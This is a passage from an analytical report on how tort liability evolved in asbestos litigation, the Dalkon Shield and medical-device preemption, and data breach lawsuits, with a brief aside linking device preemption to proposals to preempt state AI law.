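Plaintiffs filed 25,000 more suits in the decade after *Borel*. Their lawyers gradually obtained company documents from the 1930s, and juries who saw them often awarded punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Insurance often does not cover punitive damages, so many defendants began to settle instead of fighting every claim.

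RAND found that by the mid-1980s, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants had learned to file claims in large groups and negotiate over each group as a whole. Defendants would pay something for the weak claims to settle the strong ones. Firms also organized mass screenings of workers and sued for everyone who showed signs of exposure. Ten firms filed about a quarter of new claims against the major defendants in 1985, and about three-quarters in 1995.

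Settlement became routine while courts were still deciding what the law was. In 1981 a federal judge in Texas ruled that other asbestos manufacturers could no longer contest certain points that *Borel* had decided. The Fifth Circuit reversed that order in 1982 in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*. As late as 1991, California's supreme court was deciding whether a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that science could not have revealed the risk at the time, and it held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* that it could (Panelli, 1991).

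Time limits now led people who were not ill to sue. In most states, a worker who learned of scars on the lining of the lungs had to sue soon or lose the right to, even without symptoms. Some courts responded by creating inactive dockets, where a claim could wait, without payment, until the person's health worsened. Many states also let someone who had sued over scarring sue again after developing cancer. Even so, by the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND's evidence suggests that most of these claimants could still carry out everyday activities normally.

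### Bankruptcy trusts and failed class settlements

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still profitable and had more than $2 billion in assets, but it faced more than 15,000 suits and could not predict how many would follow. It filed under Chapter 11, which halts lawsuits against a company while it keeps operating and negotiates a plan with its creditors. Under the eventual plan, a $2.5 billion trust took over the asbestos claims. Victims could collect from the trust but could no longer sue the reorganized company.

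In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code. At least 75% of current asbestos claimants must vote for the plan, and the court can then direct present and future claims to the trust. People who have not yet fallen ill have no vote. White argues that the voting rule favors claimants with little or no impairment, because they are numerous and will accept a plan that pays each a small amount. Seriously ill people are too few to block such a plan. Many trusts pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value.

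Bankruptcies spread asbestos litigation to other companies, whereas bankruptcy had resolved the suits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. When one asbestos defendant stopped paying, plaintiffs pursued companies that were still solvent, which could owe the bankrupt company's share under joint and several liability. Plaintiffs sued Sears for selling products that contained asbestos, Gerber for owning factories that contained it, and 3M for making a respirator that did not keep it out. At least 73 companies with substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, 36 of them since 2000.

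Defendants also tried to settle with all victims at once. In 1991 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent every federal asbestos case to one judge in Philadelphia. About twenty defendants then made two agreements with leading plaintiffs' lawyers. One paid the lawyers' existing clients. The other, a class action settlement, would bind people who had not yet sued, including many who were not yet ill.

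The Supreme Court rejected the class settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) because members of the class had too little in common and their interests conflicted. Sick people wanted generous payments immediately, while healthy people who had breathed the dust needed a fund that would last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain fairly for both groups. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Court rejected a settlement that gave class members no right to opt out. Its supporters argued that this was justified because the money was limited, but they had not shown that anything except the agreement itself limited it. After the two decisions, 22 defendants quickly filed for bankruptcy.

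Congress did not provide an alternative to lawsuits. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) counts at least fifteen failed reform bills since the 1970s. Some would have limited payment to people who met medical criteria, and others would have replaced lawsuits with a national fund. Companies and insurers could not agree on how much each should pay into a fund, and unions and many plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the medical criteria.

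RAND estimates that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 defendants. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Claimants kept 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went to defense costs and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and other legal expenses.

Asbestos litigation continues, but there is no national registry of suits, so the best recent figures come from KCIC (2026), a consultancy that works for defendant companies. By the end of January 2026 it had counted 4,244 suits filed in 2025, according to Weitz & Luxenberg, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. This figure cannot be compared directly with RAND's count of claimants, because one suit may include many people and the trusts handle other claims outside court. In *Asbestos-Linked Lung Cancer Claims Hit a Record High*, Rodgers (2026) reports that 1,714 of the 2025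 suits concerned lung cancer, 48% more than in 2015. According to Legal Newsline, KCIC attributes recent shifts in where plaintiffs file largely to the growing number of suits alleging that Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder contained asbestos.

### Why American companies stopped using asbestos

American asbestos use peaked at 803,000 metric tons in 1973 and had fallen to about 50 tons by 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan attributes the decline to health and liability concerns, which led companies to switch to other materials.

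American asbestos use peaked in the year of *Borel*, but federal regulators had also just begun to limit workplace dust. White concedes that this timing makes the effects of liability and regulation hard to separate, and bases the argument that liability reduced asbestos use on what happened next. Federal regulation stayed weak through the 1970s while lawsuits multiplied, and by the end of the decade producers had removed asbestos from many products. The Environmental Protection Agency did not attempt a general ban until 1989, and an appeals court set most of it aside in 1991. By 1994 American companies were using only about 25,000 tons a year. A full ban on imports of raw asbestos came in May 2024, when hardly any use remained.

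Safer substitutes for many uses of asbestos had existed since the 1930s, but manufacturers adopted them widely only once asbestos became a legal and commercial risk. Their availability made the switch possible but does not explain its timing.

Europe provides a rough comparison, because injured people there rarely sued. In 1986 Britain had four times as many mesothelioma cases per person as the United States but only a fifth as many legal claims. White finds that European use declined more slowly than American use, and credits the bans of the 1990s with the sharp drop. Gee and Greenberg's figures weaken that argument somewhat, because imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tons a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 tons by 1993, before several of the bans. Liability probably made the American decline start earlier and go faster, but asbestos use would have fallen without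 it.

Liability may have had a small effect even before *Borel*. White says that producers began putting mild warnings on insulation in 1964 because products liability law was changing. Selikoff's findings, published that same year, explain the warnings equally well, and Wisdom wrote that the defendants in *Borel* had given "no warning at all". By the 2000s, liability gave companies less incentive to act safely. Many defendants had played only a small part in exposing anyone, and RAND points out that executives have no reason to change their conduct if they see no connection between it and what they pay.

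### Asbestos milestones

Industrial use began about 1880, but 1910 is a better date for wide deployment in the United States.

| Milestone | Date | Years from 1880 | Years from 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 1929, by employees; 1966, Tomplait's suit against manufacturers | 49; 86 | 19; 56 |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | 1973, *Borel* | 93 | 63 |
| Mass claims | Late 1970s | about 98 | about 68 |
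| Settled rule | Mid-1980s, for the main manufacturers | about 105 | about 75 |
| Design response | Late 1970s, removal from many products | about 98 | about 68 |

The settled rule never extended to the thousands of companies that plaintiffs sued later, whose responsibility remained in dispute. The court in *Borel* held manufacturers liable 43 years after Merewether and Price published the survey that established the danger, a shorter lag than any of the lags to *Borel* in the table.

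## Medical devices, from the Dalkon Shield to federal immunity

Clarence Borel could sue asbestos manufacturers under strict liability only because Texas had adopted the rule two years earlier. People injured by medical devices since the 1970s have rarely had to wait for such a rule. The rule that makes manufacturers liable already exists, so the lags run to years rather than decades. Each kind of device still has its own lag, because patients must prove that the particular contraceptive or hip implant is defective and hurt them. Devices also provide the clearest example of liability being removed after it was established. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred most injury claims over the devices that federal regulators review most thoroughly.

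### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was an intrauterine device (IUD), a piece of plastic about the size of a dime that a doctor placed in the uterus to prevent pregnancy. A.H. Robins, a Virginia company known for cough syrup and lip balm, bought the rights in June 1970 and began selling the device nationally in January 1971. No federal rule then required a company to test an IUD before selling it, and Robins had not tested the Dalkon Shield.

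The Dalkon Shield's advertising relied on one study of 640 insertions, which reported a pregnancy rate of 1.1% a year. According to Justice Allegrucci's opinion in *Tetuan v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1987), the doctor who ran the study had not disclosed a financial stake in the device. Three days before Robins bought the device, one of its employees had recorded data that implied a rate of at least 5.3%. The campaign still succeeded, and by September 1972, 80% of doctors who inserted IUDs were using the Dalkon Shield.

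The worst danger came from the string that doctors used to check the device's position and remove it. Other IUDs had a single strand, but the Dalkon Shield had a bundle of fibers inside an open-ended nylon sheath, which could draw fluid upward like a wick and carry bacteria into the normally sterile uterus. Justice Quinn's opinion in *Palmer v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1984) describes how a supervisor at a Robins subsidiary demonstrated the wicking in 1971 and the company's director of pharmaceutical research ordered no change. In June 1972 a doctor who consulted for Robins warned that women who became pregnant with the device in place were having septic abortions (miscarriages caused by infection). Robins did not contact him about the warning until after it had stopped selling the device.

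U.S. sales of the Dalkon Shield stopped in June 1974 at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. U.S. Courts' *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Congregations*, a survey of large injury litigations, reports that at least 15 American women died of septic abortions related to the device.

The first Dalkon Shield trial began in Kansas in late 1974. The plaintiff, Connie Deemer, had become pregnant while using the device and suffered a perforated uterus. She won in February 1975, and the jury awarded her $10,000 in compensatory damages and $75,000 in punitive damages, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. That year, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation began sending the federal suits to one court in Kansas, which eventually handled 1,136 of them. Over the next six years, Robins often settled, and it won about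 half the cases that went to trial, according to the Arthur J. Morris Law Library's *Dalkon Shield Claimants Trust Collection*.

Carie Palmer, who had lost her uterus and ovaries after a septic abortion, sued Robins in Colorado in December 1975, claiming negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. In 1979 a jury awarded her $600,000 in compensation and $6.2 million in punitive damages, together more than half of Robins's roughly $11 million in sales of the device. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1984. It did not need to create a new rule, because manufacturers already had a duty to warn of hidden dangers. Much of the appeal concerned evidence, and the court held that jurors could see reports of other women's injuries as proof that Robins had known of the danger.

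By 1980, women were filing hundreds of new claims and juries were awarding far larger sums. *The Right Question* (*Los Angeles Times*) describes how plaintiffs' lawyers began using the deposition of Tuttle, a former Robins lawyer, and how judges grew hostile to Robins over destroyed or withheld evidence. In May 1985, a Kansas jury awarded Loretta Tetuan more than $9 million.

### Bankruptcy and a trust with money left over

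Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985 with more than 5,000 unresolved claims, assuming that few more would follow and that it could soon return to business. The court then advertised worldwide for claimants and received more than 300,000 claims, of which 197,000 remained after it sent out a questionnaire. By December 1987, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *$2.47-Billion Dalkon Shield Fund Ordered*, Robins had paid $520 million to resolve 9,400 cases, an average of about $55,000. Experts estimated that the remaining claims would cost between $1.2 billion and $7 billion, and the judge set the figure at $2.475 billion.

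American Home Products, a larger drug company, bought Robins and supplied most of that money to a trust. Liability ended Robins's independence but did not ruin its owners, because American Home Products also paid the shareholders $700 million, including more than $300 million to the Robins family.

The trust offered $725 to any woman who signed a statement that the device had injured her, and 133,000 users and relatives took this option. Women whose medical records tied their injuries to the device received $31,000 on average. Of about 47,000 claims in that category, only 90 went to trial. The trust used its leftover money to roughly double the payments of everyone who had received more than $725.

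Many asbestos trusts, by contrast, paid a small fraction of each claim's agreed value. The Dalkon Shield trust could more easily estimate how many people it would have to pay, because the device had one manufacturer, American sales had lasted three years, and most injuries appeared quickly.

| Milestone | Date | Years from 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| First suit | 1974 at the latest, Deemer's suit | 3 at most |
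| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | 1984 at the latest, *Palmer* | 13 at most |
| Mass claims | 1975, first grouping of federal suits; about 1980, hundreds of new claims | 4; about 9 |
| Settled rule | 1989, compensation trust fully in effect | 18 |
| Design response | 1984, offer to pay for removal | 13 |

The last date is the least certain. Robins stopped selling the device before any jury had ruled against it, so the FDA's request better explains that decision. In 1980 Robins advised about 200,000 doctors to remove the device from women who had used it for more than three years, and in 1984, ten years after the last American sale, it offered to pay for removals. Liability was probably the main motive for the offer, because about 3,500 claims were outstanding by then and every woman still wearing the device was a possible plaintiff.

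### Two routes to market

Pressure to regulate devices predated the Dalkon Shield suits. In 1970 a government committee under the physician Theodore Cooper searched a decade of medical literature and counted about 10,000 injuries linked to medical devices, 731 of them fatal. Robins expected a device law, and an internal memo that November recommended studying the Dalkon Shield partly so that the company would have data to present when the law took effect.

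In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, now mostly have to register their factories. Each of the other two classes corresponds roughly to its own route to market.

Premarket approval, the demanding route, applies to most Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves. The manufacturer must submit evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to make any change that affects the device's safety.

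The lighter route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The manufacturer only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent," in intended use and technology, to one already on the market. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested for safety. Most Class II devices take this route. By 2012 most new Class III devices did too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012), because the FDA had not yet required full approval for many types.

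Manufacturers have a strong reason to prefer 510(k) clearance, the lighter route to market, over premarket approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which reaching the market cost an average of $24 million through clearance and $75 million through approval. Between 1995 and 2020, companies filed 86,856 new applications for clearance and 888 for approval.

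### How the Supreme Court read one clause

The 1976 act bars states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress plainly meant to stop states from writing their own device regulations, but it was less clear whether the clause also barred injury suits. A jury that finds a design defective does not issue a regulation, yet the manufacturer may have to change the design to avoid paying damages again.

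Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker wire failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k) after only comparing it with older models. Because the agency had never decided how a safe pacemaker should work, the Supreme Court found no federal design requirement for a jury to contradict and let Lohr sue over the design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval.

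*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery. This device had premarket approval, and the Court ruled for the manufacturer by eight votes to one. Approval does impose federal requirements, because the company must make the device exactly as the FDA approved it. A verdict that the design should have been safer would add a state requirement, which the preemption clause forbids. The ruling covers claims of negligence, strict liability and breach of implied warranty.

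Patients can still bring one kind of claim, in which the manufacturer broke an FDA rule and state law allows damages for that violation. Courts call these claims "parallel" because they require no more of the company than federal law does. In practice it is hard to tell which claims qualify, and the Congressional Research Service found that lower courts disagreed about manufacturing-defect claims, among others.

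Supporters of the ruling argue that FDA scientists weigh a device's benefits against its risks for all patients, whereas jurors see only the person it injured. This argument is good for risks the FDA knew about when it approved a device, but much weaker for dangers that appear later, because the FDA depends on manufacturers for information and lawsuits have sometimes uncovered problems it missed. Riegel's lawyer also asked whether Congress, passing a safety law just after the Dalkon Shield injuries, could have meant to protect manufacturers from lawsuits by their victims. Before 2004, the FDA itself held that its approval did not block injury suits.

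Bills to reverse *Riegel* failed in 2009 and 2010. Patients thus lost most of their claims 32 years after Congress passed the act, without any vote to take those claims away. The claims had never been fully secure, because courts had long disagreed about the act's preemption clause. Still, the decision shows that federal law can withdraw most of a liability regime that has existed for decades. Proposals to preempt state AI law would also withdraw most of the existing liability regime.

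### Surgical mesh

After *Riegel*, a patient's right to sue depended largely on the route a device had taken to market. Surgeons had long used plastic mesh to repair hernias, and manufacturers later sold similar mesh for insertion through the vagina to support sagging pelvic organs. The FDA began clearing it for that use in 2002, through 510(k) and without requiring clinical trials. In some women the mesh wore through the surrounding tissue, causing severe pain and leading to repeated operations.

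Because of *Lohr*, the clearance did not block their suits. In 2010 the Judicial Panel sent suits against the manufacturer C.R. Bard to a federal judge in West Virginia. It later sent him suits against other mesh manufacturers, and the total passed 100,000. Bard wanted to tell jurors that the FDA had cleared its mesh. The judge refused because clearance is weak evidence of safety and hearing about it might mislead jurors. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld that decision along with a $2 million verdict. Mass claims therefore came eight years after 2002, and a lasting ruling came within fourteen years. Both lags are close to those for the Dalkon Shield.

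The FDA moved this kind of mesh into Class III in 2016, so manufacturers had to apply for premarket approval. In 2019 it found that the remaining applicants had not shown their products were safe and effective enough, and ordered them to stop selling the mesh. If the agency had approved it, *Riegel* would have protected the manufacturers from most later claims over the design.

### Lawsuits and new products

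Individual cases rarely show whether liability changed a product. Medical devices offer better evidence, because the FDA records every application and many reports of harm, and economists can compare thousands of products over time.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched each company's FDA applications, category by category, with multidistrict litigation (MDL) over its devices. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, totaling 215,483 cases, but it involved only 28 of 2,089 product categories. Their basic method was to compare a company's applications in the same category between years with and without active litigation, after allowing for changes that affected everyone.

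In categories that attracted litigation, companies filed at least one application for a new device in 37% of the years when no litigation was active. During litigation, that share fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The drop was about half as large for unsued rivals in the same category. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended, but the median litigation lasted about seven years. The companies did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

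Part of the explanation is legal advice against redesigning a device during a lawsuit, which can delay the safer design that the suit is supposed to encourage. Plaintiffs may use the new version as evidence that the old one was defective. Industry insiders confirmed this worry to Galasso and Luo. The timing also fits this explanation, because applications stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it lasted.

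A third factor, such as bad publicity, might also lead a company to launch fewer products and attract more suits. To address this, the study compares devices whose problems were more or less visible to the public. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers report problems in summaries that it never published, and these came to cover 5.8 million reports. Suits became more likely as public reports increased, but hidden reports made no difference, which shows how far liability depends on whether plaintiffs' lawyers can find out about injuries. The comparison again showed litigation reducing new products, and by more than the basic estimate.

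*Riegel*, decided in 2008, provided a second test. Litigation over devices with premarket approval then fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices with 510(k) clearance, so the ruling did reduce suits.

Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation also appeared safer, with fewer reports of death and injury and a smaller share of reports involving serious harm. Patents mentioning safety became more common during litigation and then fell back. The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on new products because nobody had figures for how many patients used each device, and a device can have few injury reports either because it is safe or because few doctors use it. The main estimate is also limited because it is based on a small number of litigated categories at large companies, and it shrinks by half, to the edge of statistical significance, when the comparison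 is restricted to very similar technologies.

### Approvals after *Riegel*

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, studied how manufacturers responded to their new protection. If fear of lawsuits had held manufacturers back, approvals should have risen most where lawsuits had been the greatest threat. The paper compared high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling, and found that approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the others. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, in ways consistent with liability having shifted from manufacturers to doctors.

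This is good evidence that companies notice a technical ruling on preemption and act on it, but it does not show whether patients benefited. An additional high-risk device on the market could be a valuable heart valve that liability had kept off it, or a device that the company should have tested for longer. The comparison assumes that nothing else after 2008 affected the two groups of categories differently.

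### Devices that the FDA stopped reviewing

Rogers studied a change in the opposite direction. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. A move from Class II to Class I ends the review before sale and, according to Rogers, means the manufacturer can no longer cite FDA clearance in its legal defense. If liability makes companies careful, such devices should become safer even though the FDA regulates them less.

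Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in their class, with devices that treat related conditions, and with devices that the FDA moved later. After the move to Class I, yearly reports of hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison devices. Deaths fell by 40% to 70%, but that estimate is uncertain because they had averaged only 0.2 a year for each type of device. The chance that at least one patent in a given year emphasized safety roughly doubled. Safety did not change consistently for 12 types of device that moved from Class III to Class II, and so kept some review, though one comparison suggested more hospitalizations.

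Two further results support the view that liability caused the safety gains. The gains were concentrated in large companies, which have assets to lose, whereas a small company can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA released another group of devices, whose manufacturers already had no legal protection, and safety did not improve.

But this explanation is hard to reconcile with *Lohr*. The main analysis includes devices that the FDA released in 1998, two years after the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance does not bar design claims. By then a manufacturer that kept its clearance should have been almost as exposed as one that lost it, so a difference in liability cannot easily explain a 61% drop. Rogers writes that many cleared devices enjoyed substantial protection in the 1990s and that some still do. Evidence of compliance may also help a company persuade a jury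 even when it cannot block the suit. These points only partly resolve the conflict. The safety figures are also mostly raw counts of reports. Rogers could adjust for use in only 15 types of device, though the improvement appeared there too.

### Where the studies conflict

The sources disagree most sharply about whether 510(k) clearance protects a manufacturer from liability. Galasso and Luo use cleared devices as the group that remained open to suits after *Riegel*, while Rogers's explanation requires clearance to have given manufacturers valuable protection. Part of the difference is timing, since Galasso and Luo's comparison concerns the years around 2008 and Rogers's relies heavily on the 1990s. But after *Lohr*, Galasso and Luo's assumption is closer to the law.

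The evidence also conflicts on whether the threat of liability discourages innovation. Gentry and McMichael found more approvals in risky categories after the threat receded. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that companies patented fewer devices when states reduced doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less need for safer equipment. Both findings can be right, because patents measure invention and approvals measure what companies decide to sell. In the 2024 results, approvals fell during litigation while patenting held up. A company facing liability may keep looking for a safer device but wait years to launch it.

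## Data breaches, from notification laws to class settlements

Galasso and Luo found that injury reports about medical devices led to lawsuits only when the public could see them. Similarly, until 2003 companies rarely told people about data breaches, in which outsiders obtain personal information that a company holds. Suits over breaches multiplied once state laws required companies to tell the people affected. Judges still disagree in 2026 about whether people can sue when thieves have stolen their data but not used it, yet companies routinely pay to settle such suits.

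### How breaches became public

Unlike a driver whose wheel collapses, a person whose Social Security number is stolen by a hacker may not find out until someone borrows money in her name. Even then, she has nobody to sue, because many companies hold her number and she cannot tell which one lost it. Breaches were nevertheless common before 2003. SC Magazine's *The Year of Compliance* notes that they had been happening for as long as companies had run computer systems.

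California's SB 1386 took effect on July 1, 2003. It requires anyone who does business in California to tell residents when an unauthorized person has acquired, or probably has acquired, their unencrypted personal data, according to CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386*. Companies could avoid having to send these notices by encrypting their files.

California's notification law drew national attention in February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker with about 19 billion records, disclosed that it had sold personal data on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) credits this breach with putting notification on Congress's agenda. ChoicePoint at first wrote only to Californians. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005), it agreed to tell everyone else after attorneys general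 from 19 states pressed it to. California's privacy chief told Pew that nobody would have known about the breach without the state's law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005) reported that by May 2005 six more states had passed notification laws and twenty others were considering them. The last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, followed in 2018. Notification laws reached every state in 15 years, whereas the *MacPherson* rule took 50. Legislatures, unlike courts, did not have to wait for a suitable dispute, and national companies that already notified Californians could cheaply extend the practice to other states.

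Most of these laws required a letter to victims but did not specify who should pay for the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained $10 million in penalties and $5 million in consumer compensation from ChoicePoint, according to Crowell & Moring's *To Notify or Not to Notify* (2006). Other victims had to rely on ordinary tort and contract law, but because of the letters, their lawyers had a named company to sue and thousands of possible clients. In 2007, after hackers took more than 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the federal suits to one court in Massachusetts.

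### Whether theft alone is an injury

Suppose hackers copy an insurer's records, including one customer's name, address and driver's license number. The insurer writes to her and offers a year of free credit monitoring. She checks her accounts every week and finds nothing wrong. She has standing to seek damages in federal court only if the theft itself counts as a concrete injury.

Meal's *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* explains that few victims can trace a loss to a particular breach, and that having to prove each loss separately makes a class action nearly impossible. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore need an injury shared by everyone whose data was stolen. If courts accept the theft alone as an injury, one breach can produce a class of millions.

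In 2010 the customer could have sued in the western states. *Krottner v. Starbucks Corporation* concerned a stolen laptop that held unencrypted data on about 97,000 employees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, noted that people exposed to toxic substances can sue for medical monitoring before they fall ill, and held that a credible threat of identity theft was likewise enough for standing. But on the same day, it upheld the dismissal of the employees' negligence and contract claims, which the trial judge had rejected because Washington law did not recognize their injury.

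After a Supreme Court ruling three years later, many judges would have dismissed the customer's case at the outset. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), human rights groups feared that the government was intercepting their communications but could not show that it was. The Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Many trial judges then dismissed suits by breach victims who had not suffered fraud, according to Patterson Belknap's *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015).

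The Seventh Circuit refused to read *Clapper* that way. Hackers had exposed about 350,000 payment cards at the department store Neiman Marcus, and thieves had used 9,200 of them. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group* (2015), Judge Wood pointed out that the human rights groups in *Clapper* only suspected interception, whereas the store did not dispute the breach. Wood asked why hackers would steal customers' data if they did not mean to use it. Only 2.6% of the cards had shown fraud, so the argument depended heavily on the inference that the hackers would use the rest. Wood also took the store's offer of free monitoring as a sign that the risk was real. If victims had to wait for fraud before suing, the store could more easily argue that the fraud came from another breach.

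In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about a website that published false details of a man's life, the Supreme Court added another test. It held that a company can break a statute without concretely injuring anyone, and told judges to compare intangible harms with those that courts have traditionally recognized. Appeals courts stayed divided over whether the risk of future fraud was enough to sue. At one point before 2021, five circuits had found it insufficient and four had accepted it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

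*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) seemed likely to end the dispute in the companies' favor. The credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to third parties. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) explains that those 1,853 had standing because their injury resembled defamation, while the other 6,332 did not. The Supreme Court accepted that a serious risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but held that risk alone cannot support a claim for damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and, because she arrives safely, has nothing to sue over.

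The TransUnion ruling doesn't necessarily defeat the insurer's customer, because thieves already have the customer's license number, whereas the 6,332 reports had never left TransUnion. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* predicted that people whose data nobody had misused would probably lack standing. Appeals courts in Boston, New York and Philadelphia have since let breach victims sue. According to Morrison Foerster's *No Injury, No Data Breach Claims?*, the Philadelphia court considered who had taken the data, whether anyone had misused it and whether it was useful for fraud.

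In a case that closely matches the example, hackers obtained nearly 3 million driver's license numbers from Elephant Insurance in 2022. Judge Richardson, writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), compared the theft with an old privacy tort, the public disclosure of private facts. Two plaintiffs had found their numbers on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. They could seek damages because many people could now obtain information that the plaintiffs had good reason to keep private. Two other plaintiffs could not, because only the hackers were known to have their numbers. None of the four could rely on the risk of future fraud, since an earlier ruling had found even a 33% chance of identity theft too low.

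Meal objects that the court treats a listing as publicity even though it says in the same opinion that it is unrealistic to assume a thief will soon acquire any particular number. The objection is strong, but the court's theory requires only that many people could get the number, as they could from a newspaper with few readers.

From Maryland to South Carolina, the customer can now sue only if her number turns up for sale or someone misuses it. In Chicago, finding it for sale might not be enough, because the Seventh Circuit held in 2023 that a license number is too neutral for its disclosure to count as this kind of injury. She would have a better chance in the western states if the insurer had exposed her medical information. In *Black v. IEC Group* (2026), an employee of a health plan administrator mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet of members' health data to other members. The Ninth Circuit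 held that this disclosure was itself an injury, similar to a breach of confidence. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) note in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the court did not decide whether people can sue when hackers enter a system but nobody can show that they took or viewed the data.

State courts set their own standing rules, but those rules can also block data breach suits. The National Law Review reports that the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff who alleged only an increased risk of identity theft lacked standing.

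### The duty to protect data

Even with standing, the customer has to show that the insurer owed her a duty to protect her data from criminals and that state law compensates purely financial losses.

Customers had an early success in *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), a case over card numbers stolen from a grocery chain. The federal appeals court in Boston held that Maine law let them recover the cost of replacing cards and guarding against fraud, if those steps were reasonable. Thieves had already used some of the stolen numbers, which made the precautions easier to justify.

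Pennsylvania's supreme court went further in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had taken the Social Security numbers, bank details and other data of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital system, and thieves had used some of the data to file false tax returns. Two lower courts ruled for UPMC, but the supreme court reversed them. It held that UPMC had a duty to take reasonable care because it had required employees to hand over the data and then stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate protection. The hackers' crime was foreseeable enough that it did not excuse UPMC. The court also let employees recover purely financial losses because the duty existed independently of any contract.

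Six months later, Georgia's supreme court reached a different result in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019). A state employee had emailed a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about a thousand recipients. The court found no general duty in Georgia law to protect such information.

Trial judges also reach different results on similar-looking claims. Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit* reports that a Florida judge let negligence and contract claims over a 2025 breach go ahead. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* reports that a Michigan judge permanently dismissed a negligence suit over another 2025 incident, in which patients complained of more spam calls. The alleged facts may explain the difference, but a company cannot easily predict which allegations a judge will accept.

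### Fixed damages and the Equifax settlement

Since January 2020, California's consumer privacy law has let residents claim $100 to $750 each, without proving a financial loss, when thieves take certain unencrypted data because a business lacked reasonable security. The state now adjusts these amounts for inflation. At the original rates, a breach affecting one million Californians could cost $100 million to $750 million. Federal courts still require a concrete injury, so plaintiffs who have lost nothing have a reason to file in state court.

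The largest settlement of the period came before that law took effect. Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken data on about 147 million people. In July 2019 it settled claims by federal regulators, nearly all the states and a class of victims for at least $575 million and potentially $700 million, which is less than $5 per person even at the higher figure.

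Victims could claim documented losses or free credit monitoring. Those who already had monitoring could ask for $125 instead, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. So many people applied within days that the FTC warned them to expect far less than $125. Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years. The settlement left undecided whether Equifax, a Georgia company, had owed a duty of care under Georgia law after *McConnell*.

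### Which breaches led to suits

Equifax was far from typical. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined the court records of more than 230 federal suits filed between 2000 and 2010 to see which breaches companies were sued over and which suits they settled.

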